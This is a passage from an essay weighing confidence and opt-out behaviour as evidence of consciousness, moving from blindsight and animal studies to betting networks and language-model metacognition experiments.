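Shea and Heyes mention trace conditioning as a popular candidate for a sign of consciousness in animals. If a tone sounds and a puff of air hits the eye before the tone ends, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they notice the connection. In trace conditioning, the puff comes shortly after the tone has stopped, and people seem to learn only if they notice the connection. Learning across the gap might therefore be evidence that an animal is conscious.

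In *Consciousness doesn't do that*, published in January 2026, Michel argues that most of this research fails to show what researchers think it shows. The methods that make a stimulus unconscious usually also make it hard to perceive at all. If a mask reduces d′ from 2 to 0.3, people will identify the stimulus 56% of the time instead of 84%, and will do worse at anything that depends on identifying it, even if consciousness contributes nothing. Michel concludes that finding such abilities in animals "should not convince the skeptics one bit".

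Michel uses "signal strength" to mean how well a subject can tell a stimulus apart from others, and wants experimenters to keep it equal when they compare conscious and unconscious perception. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, praises Michel's paper but questions this step because signal strength might be part of consciousness. If it is, holding it constant would remove some of what the experimenter wants to study.

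Height and bone length illustrate the problem. Comparing only people with equally long bones would be a poor way to study whether height helps in basketball. Michel had replied to this sort of objection that consciousness and signal strength can vary separately, as they do in blindsight. But height and bone length can also vary separately, because people are 1 to 2 centimetres taller in the morning than at night. Comparing the same players in the morning and the evening would hold bone length constant, but it would miss most of the effect of height and add time of day as a confound.

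The same mistake is possible when a cause has some of its effect through another factor. Suppose a degree raises income by £10,000 a year, £7,000 of it by giving people access to better jobs. A researcher who compares only people in the same jobs will find an effect of £3,000. Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness might similarly have some of its effects through signal strength. According to global workspace theory, for instance, being available for telling stimuli apart may be part of what makes information conscious. An experimenter who equalises signal strength would then be assuming the theory is false.

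Michel replies in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post that blindsight is nothing like a centimetre of height, since some patients do very well without consciousness. Michel adds that global workspace theorists can't make all discrimination depend on the workspace, because they accept that some of it is unconscious. Most of the paper's criticisms would still hold under a weaker requirement, that the unconscious condition include some useful unconscious vision. Without this requirement, giving volunteers glasses so blurry that they can barely see would make every visual ability seem to require consciousness.

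Schwitzgebel agrees with most of this, and the weaker demand is hard to reject. That demand alone casts doubt on trace conditioning as a marker of consciousness, unless experimenters can show that people who did not notice the connection still registered the tone well.

The objection to matching accuracy is less of a problem for confidence than for most other markers. As Michel mentions in the comments, GY's bets were worse on his blind side even when his accuracy was the same on both sides. If matching accuracy removes part of the effect of consciousness, the real effect on his bets was larger than the one Persaud and colleagues found. The objection therefore does little to weaken premise 3, though GY's brain damage remains a complication, as time of day would be for the basketball players.

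Another way around the problem is to find a task in which consciously seeing the stimulus reverses its effect. Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues tried this in 2021 with people and rhesus monkeys. A cue on one side of a screen signalled that a target would appear on the other. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, both species used it to look at the target sooner. When it lasted 33 milliseconds, too short for people to see it consciously, both were slower, as if the cue had drawn their eyes to the wrong side.

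The monkeys matched people in both conditions, which makes the analogy closer than a single shared ability would. But the short cue was also a weaker signal, and it might have been strong enough to attract the eyes but too weak to teach the rule. The evidence would be stronger if monkeys did *worse* as an unconscious cue got clearer. GY showed this pattern when Persaud and Cowey asked him to indicate where a target had not appeared. He did worse than chance on his blind side, and increasing the contrast made him worse still.

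### Starting from a theory of human consciousness

Rosenthal doubts that any list of behaviours can show whether an animal is conscious. What an animal does depends on what its mental states represent, and unconscious states can represent the same things as conscious ones. Researchers therefore need a theory of what makes a state conscious. They have to develop it from the human case, because that is how we learned what "conscious" means, and only then apply it to animals.

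A rhesus monkey called Helen is Rosenthal's main example of how behaviour can mislead. In the 1960s, researchers at Cambridge removed her primary visual cortex. She later learned to walk around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies. Rosenthal sees no serious doubt that she did all this without conscious vision, since people with such damage lose conscious vision in the affected area.

That conclusion already assumes a version of premise 4, that the damage does to a monkey's experience what it does to a person's. Only one person, a patient called TN, is known to have blindsight across the whole visual field, and TN can avoid obstacles but not fluently or comfortably. Rosenthal suggests that TN, who was 52 when the damage occurred, was too used to relying on conscious vision. Helen might instead have had some conscious vision left. Either way, her case shows that skilled behaviour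 is hard to interpret.

Rosenthal would apply the higher-order thought theory. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice. Rosenthal argues that it can register this only by having simple thoughts about its own sensations, and on this theory those thoughts make the sensations conscious. By this argument, many animals also have conscious sensations, because they too have to connect sights with sounds. But thoughts about one's own *thoughts* come from learning to talk about them, so an animal's thoughts are never conscious.

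Rosenthal takes self-monitoring in apes and monkeys as a sign that they can have thoughts about their own mental states. But if a monkey's judgment that it is probably right is one of these thoughts, then on this theory the judgment isn't conscious. The monkey might consciously see the dots and bet well on them without consciously feeling sure.

The argument about babies is open to doubt, because a baby can learn that a face goes with a voice by connecting two features of its mother, without thinking about its own sensations. Rosenthal answers that the baby has access to those features only through its sensations. This is true, but having a sensation isn't the same as representing that one has it. And if Proust is right that animals can monitor themselves without representing their states as mental, their bets don't show that they can have higher-order thoughts.

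Other theories and definitions give different results. Nieder (2022), in *In search for consciousness in animals*, agrees that complex behaviour doesn't require consciousness by default, but proposes working memory and voluntary attention as signs of it. Nieder finds both in mammals and birds, and simple forms in some fish, but not in reptiles or amphibians. Birds therefore qualify as a group, although pigeons haven't reliably passed tests of confidence. Nieder acknowledges that some researchers think working memory can be unconscious, so using it as a sign of consciousness needs the same kind of support as using confidence does.

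Disagreement among theorists limits how sure anyone should be of a conclusion about animals that depends on a disputed theory, though Rosenthal is right that it doesn't refute any one theory. Hakwan Lau, who accepts much of the evidence linking confidence to awareness in people, wrote in The Transmitter in 2024 that findings about other mammals and birds are perhaps suggestive but far from definitive.

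### Evidence from a marker that can occur unconsciously

A behaviour that sometimes occurs unconsciously can still be evidence of consciousness, as long as it is more likely in a conscious animal than in an unconscious one. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that rhesus monkeys are aware of anything. She gives them a 90% chance of passing a demanding test of confidence if they are aware and a 60% chance if they aren't. For pigeons, she thinks the chances are 30% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how passing and failing can differ as evidence.

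| Species | Likely to pass if aware | Likely to pass if unaware | Chance of awareness after passing | Chance of awareness after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Pigeon | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

The likelihood ratio for passing is 1.5 in both rows, so passing raises the chance of awareness from 50% to 60% for either species, even though an unaware monkey would usually pass. Failing is strong evidence against awareness in the monkey but hardly any evidence against it in the pigeon, because an aware pigeon would probably fail too.

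More opt-out and betting experiments don't necessarily add more evidence. If the observer treats the monkey's second success as independent of the first, the ratio becomes 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and her estimate rises to 69%. But an unconscious system that estimates its own accuracy well enough to pass one test might be almost certain to pass the next, in which case the second success would leave her estimate close to 60%. Passing a test that an unconscious estimator would probably fail would be stronger evidence, if anyone can design such a test.

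Michel's criticism is best understood as an attack on the numbers in the table. If past experiments show only that people do worse with weak signals, they give no reason to think that the ratio is above 1. For confidence, GY's bets and the other comparisons at equal accuracy give some reason to think it is. But these comparisons are between conscious and unconscious perception in people who are conscious of many other things. To estimate how an entirely unaware monkey would behave, researchers would need to study animals already known to be unaware, and nobody knows which animals, if any, are unaware. The 60% in the monkey's row is therefore a guess about how much a brain can do without consciousness.

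The human evidence is more useful for judging whether a monkey saw a particular light, assuming that monkeys are aware of some things. If monkeys certainly bet as GY does, his four-to-one ratio means that a high bet would raise the chance that a monkey saw the light from 50% to 80%. But an observer might think it equally possible that a monkey's bets are unrelated to its awareness, and that it bets high half the time whether or not it saw the light. If GY's rates are simplified to high bets on 80% of seen lights and 20% of unseen ones, averaging the two possibilities gives high bets on 65% of seen lights and 35% of unseen ones. A high bet would then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to only 65%. Most of the difference between 65% and 80% depends on premise 4, and betting tests on monkeys with damaged visual cortex could narrow it.

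## Opt-out and confidence tests in neural networks and language models

Nobody can test how well an animal known to be unaware bets on its own decisions. Artificial systems are the nearest substitute, because few people believe that a small computer program is aware of anything. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Fleming notes in Scientific American that Watson calculated its confidence in each answer and used that confidence to decide whether to press the buzzer. Watson's engineers designed it to do this, but other systems have had to learn to bet or opt out, which makes them a fairer comparison with monkeys.

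### Small networks that bet on their answers

An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Pasquali and colleagues built pairs of networks to reproduce Persaud and colleagues' betting results. In their simulation of blindsight, a locating network found the position of a stimulus. A betting network compared the locating network's input with its output and learned to bet high on right answers and low on wrong ones. They then tested 15 pairs on the training stimuli and on noisier versions, which stood in for the faint stimuli that GY denied seeing.

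Noise hardly changed the networks' accuracy, but it cut the share of good bets (high after a right answer or low after a wrong one) from 66% to 49%. Pasquali and colleagues considered this a close match to GY. Their counts look less similar once we separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Condition | Correct answers | High bets after correct answers | High bets after wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
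| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, noisy stimuli | 79% | 37% | 9% |
| GY, visible stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 80% | 63% | 23% |

With noisy stimuli, the networks bet high four times as often after right answers as after wrong ones, and 94% of their high bets were on right answers. Noise made them bet high less often, but their bets still predicted their accuracy well, whereas GY's bets on faint stimuli did not predict his accuracy at all.

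*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a closer match to GY's case, a trained network with simulated damage to primary visual cortex. The researchers reduced the activity in the network's first layer to 1% of normal. Its d′ stayed high, while its meta-d′ fell to about zero. The network presumably had no conscious experience to lose, so a weakened signal alone can produce good decisions with confidence that doesn't track accuracy. That makes GY's bets weaker evidence for premise 3, which ties accurate confidence to conscious information, and the argument depends more on his statement that he saw nothing.

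Pasquali and colleagues simulated the grammar experiment with two networks, one that answered and one that bet on the answers. The betting network first practised on random patterns. The researchers then reset the answering network and trained it on letter strings, but left the betting network unchanged. The betting network bet high after 51% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so some of its skill carried over to new material. Such transfer is among the best evidence that monkeys monitor their own certainty, and this result suggests that the monitoring could be very simple.

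Pasquali and colleagues say that obviously none of their networks is conscious. They still think that consciousness depends on a system learning to represent its own internal states, but they assume that a simple representation of this kind is itself unconscious unless the system also represents that representation.

### A network that learned the monkeys' task

In *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, Zhang, Cheng and Yang (2020) trained a recurrent network on Kiani and Shadlen's task, in which monkeys could take a sure reward instead of judging moving dots. The network, which carries information from one moment to the next, was trained on 750,000 simulated trials and learned to predict the next event in each trial, including the choice.

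The trained network took the sure option more often when the motion was weak or brief, and it was more accurate when it declined that option than when the option wasn't available. About 89 of its 128 internal units responded differently to the two directions of motion. When the network took the sure option, the activity of these units settled between their levels for the two directions, as it had in the monkeys' parietal neurons.

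But the network learned to opt out by imitating simulated trials that already contained this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had generated the trials using a fixed rule. The rule was to take the sure option unless the evidence for one direction exceeded the evidence for the other by more than a threshold. The threshold was 5 plus 2.5 for each time step, so after four steps the difference had to exceed 15.

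To imitate it, the network still had to estimate the strength of the evidence from noisy input, so it had something like the internal estimate that premise 2 requires. If this network isn't aware, neither sensible opting out nor the in-between activity that accompanied it in monkeys is enough for awareness. Nobody has a way to check whether small networks like this one are aware.

### Language models that delegate questions

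A language model is a much larger neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to give answers that people like. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so researchers can use the probabilities of A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question as a measure of confidence without asking the model how sure it is.

Asking language models about their own minds is unreliable because they learn from human writing, including people's descriptions of their own minds. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore adapted the opt-out design from animal research. A model first answered several hundred difficult questions about science or general facts. It then played a game in which it could answer each question or delegate it to a teammate, aiming for the highest combined number of correct answers. The prompt included the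 teammate's results on earlier questions.

A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong before. But a model could also do this by delegating questions that merely look hard, much as a monkey could decline boxes of a certain density. To account for this, Ackerman controlled statistically for topic, length, type of answer, the proportion of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

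After these controls, many models still tended to delegate the questions they had got wrong, but the effect was small. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, so earlier correctness explained at most 9% of the remaining variation in delegating. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better, but the two newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both released in August 2025), did worse than expected from that trend.

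Earlier correctness is a crude measure of confidence because it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by how widely a model spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5. The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, although they had done better than average on those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to score higher than its better member would have alone.

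Ackerman also addressed one of Hampton's alternative explanations, competition between responses. If a possible answer and the word "delegate" compete to be the next output, the model will delegate when the answer is weak, even without self-monitoring. Some models still succeeded in a version of the test where they chose whether to answer or delegate without giving the answer.

### Changing a model's confidence from inside

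In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, first without a way to abstain and then with one. The model's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's general difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information. The researchers measured difficulty by running each question 20 times with the answer options in different orders, so the model wasn't simply abstaining on questions it usually got wrong.

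GPT-4o used its confidence rather badly, though. It was right on 64% of questions when it had to answer, and on 69% of those it chose to answer. On similar questions, the area under its type 2 curve was 0.90. If confidence had bell-shaped distributions, a model that abstained strictly on its least confident answers would have got more than 90% of the rest right.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by altering the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted the difference as the model answered new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

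This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the researchers selected the trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The difference they added may therefore represent a readiness to answer, which would reduce abstention even if it were unrelated to accuracy. A better test would derive the difference from trials with no option to abstain.

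Their final experiment is more useful for premise 2. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose and less when they had been more confident. A fixed tendency to avoid certain questions can't explain this, because the right response to the same question changes with the instruction. The models seem to combine an estimate of how likely they are to be right with a rule, as the monkeys did when they took into account how many tokens they could lose.

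### Self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions

A student can predict her exam results fairly well by knowing which questions most students fail. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether language models predict their own results in a similar way. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions about facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. For questions where one model answered "yes" and another "no", they checked whether the confident model did better.

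After adjustment for differences in the models' overall ability, the confident model was about as likely to do worse as to do better. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes". Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance about as well as they matched Claude's own. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some models tried to solve the problem before stating their confidence.

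This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a model's stated confidence as self-knowledge. But the test is also hard to pass. Two students who learned everything from the same textbook will know much the same things, so one student's accurate self-assessment will also fit the other. Language models learn from similar text, and their confidence may be least reliable on the few questions where they differ. Moran and Whiting also used single yes-or-no answers, whereas Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the model's probabilities. A model could contain useful information about its accuracy and still answer "yes" too often.

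*MIRROR* (2026) presents a benchmark that gives a model the same question in separate conversations, where the model can bet points, decline to answer, pick an easier question, or use a tool such as a calculator. The benchmark also checks the model's ordinary answers for signs of doubt. If all these responses single out the same questions, they are more likely to depend on a common estimate than on the wording of one prompt.

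Some models also score well on the measures used for people. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models tasks such as deciding whether someone had deleted "the" from a sentence. Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the models used more than half, but not all, of the available evidence to judge their answers. When the prompt described one kind of mistake as risky, the models also became less likely to give the answer that could lead to it. If the M-ratio by itself measured awareness, the models would be aware of most of the information behind their answers. Using it to measure awareness therefore depends heavily on premises 3 and 4.

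The M-ratio requires a decision between two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper that used the ratio for open-ended questions, where the calculation gives a value close to 1 whatever the model does.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Experimenters can also train confidence directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small language models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Part of the increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from internal activity.

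Yax and colleagues found that the trained confidence followed two different quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its consistency is 0.69 whether or not that option is correct, but its accuracy is 90% if the option is correct and about 3% if it isn't.

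On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, one model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with the consistency of its answers. On medical topics it hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, so it was often confident about questions it reliably got wrong. Across the models, confidence tracked accuracy only on questions similar to those in training. On other questions it tracked consistency, which the models also learned to track earlier in training.

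Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a first-person form of metacognition because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They liken tracking accuracy to a third-person form because an outside observer could also learn which topics the model is good at. The distinction resembles the one between a monkey that consults its memory and one that has learned which stimuli bring food. The consistency signal carried over to new topics, so it is the better candidate for the estimate in premise 2.

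It is less clear that the trained system was monitoring itself. The training left this altered copy of the model unable to answer the questions, so the researchers took its predictions but used the original model's answers. This is closer to Pasquali's betting network than to a person judging her own answer. But Yax and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence also follows the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy, so people and the trained system may judge answers on a similar basis.

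In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to answer questions and to report whether it knew the answers. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, asked each copy a question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for correctly indicating whether it knew. They then adjusted the model towards the changes that had earned the most points.

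For a model with 3 billion parameters, type 2 d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, which was higher than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.68), although all three answered far more questions correctly. The improvement extended to other languages and to invented facts that the researchers had taught the model beforehand, so the model hadn't just memorised which questions to claim it could answer.

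Anyone who thought the small model was unaware before this training has little reason to think it is aware afterwards, because the points it earned are enough to explain its better score. Monkeys also learn to bet through rewards, but nobody selects their brains for how well their bets match their accuracy.

### Metacognition as one indicator among several

Some researchers look for signs of consciousness in how a system works, and count metacognition among those signs. The best-known list of such signs comes from a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, whose co-authors include Fleming, Michel, Peters and Schwitzgebel. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), they derived fourteen indicators from five scientific theories and assumed computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the system is made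 of.

HOT-3, an indicator from higher-order theories, requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong tendency to revise those beliefs in response to metacognitive monitoring. Declining a hard question isn't enough to meet it, because a system can decline without revising any beliefs.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of both abilities in three models. In one test, the researchers used a prompt claiming that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York. They measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from the model's internal activity as it reasoned. When they strengthened one of two competing answers inside the models, this made them give that answer in 67% to 85% of cases. After seeing examples,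 the models could often predict better than chance how strongly they represented an answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say they are not evaluating consciousness. They count any internal representation that guides the response as a belief, even if the model doesn't treat it as true. Most philosophers would require more than that. Their evidence of monitoring is also weaker than their evidence that these representations affect the answer.

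*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) includes metacognition among the features that several theories share. Finding metacognition in a system should raise our estimate of the chance that it is conscious, but only if those theories and functionalism are right. Suppose an observer gives functionalism a 50% chance of being true and thinks that no computer can be conscious if functionalism is false. If an indicator raises the chance of consciousness under functionalism from 10% to 20%, her overall estimate rises from 5% to 10%.

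Others object that behaviour tells us very little about such systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) argues that an AI could easily learn to simulate human responses without being conscious, and notes that Butlin and colleagues found no serious candidate for consciousness among the systems of 2023. The objection is strong against bets and opt-outs, because a language model can learn these behaviours from human text, which is full of people admitting doubt, skipping hard questions and asking someone who knows. It is weaker against indicators based on a system's internal workings. But training shapes those too, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' network, and someone who rejects functionalism won't accept them either.

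The same problem affects premise 4, which extends the link between confidence and awareness beyond people. For monkeys, the argument from analogy draws on shared ancestry, similar brains, and the similar effects of visual cortex damage in monkeys and people. A language model has none of these similarities. Much of its resemblance to us comes from learning to continue what people have written, which would produce human-like expressions of confidence whether or not the model was aware of anything.

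If an observer expects a trained model to pass a confidence test whether or not it is aware, a pass should not change her estimate of how likely it is to be aware. Suppose instead that a model's training text contained no talk of doubt and its training never rewarded abstaining. If it still declined the questions it was about to get wrong, and surface cues couldn't explain which ones it declined, then copying and direct reward couldn't explain its behaviour. That would be much better evidence that the model monitors itself, but premise 3 would still rest on experiments with human brains.
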